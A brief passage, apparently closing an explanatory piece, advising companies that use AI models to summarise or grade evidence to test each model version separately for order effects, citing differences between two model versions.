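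Companies that use AI models to summarize or grade evidence should also test those models for order effects. Each new version needs its own test, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differed so much.
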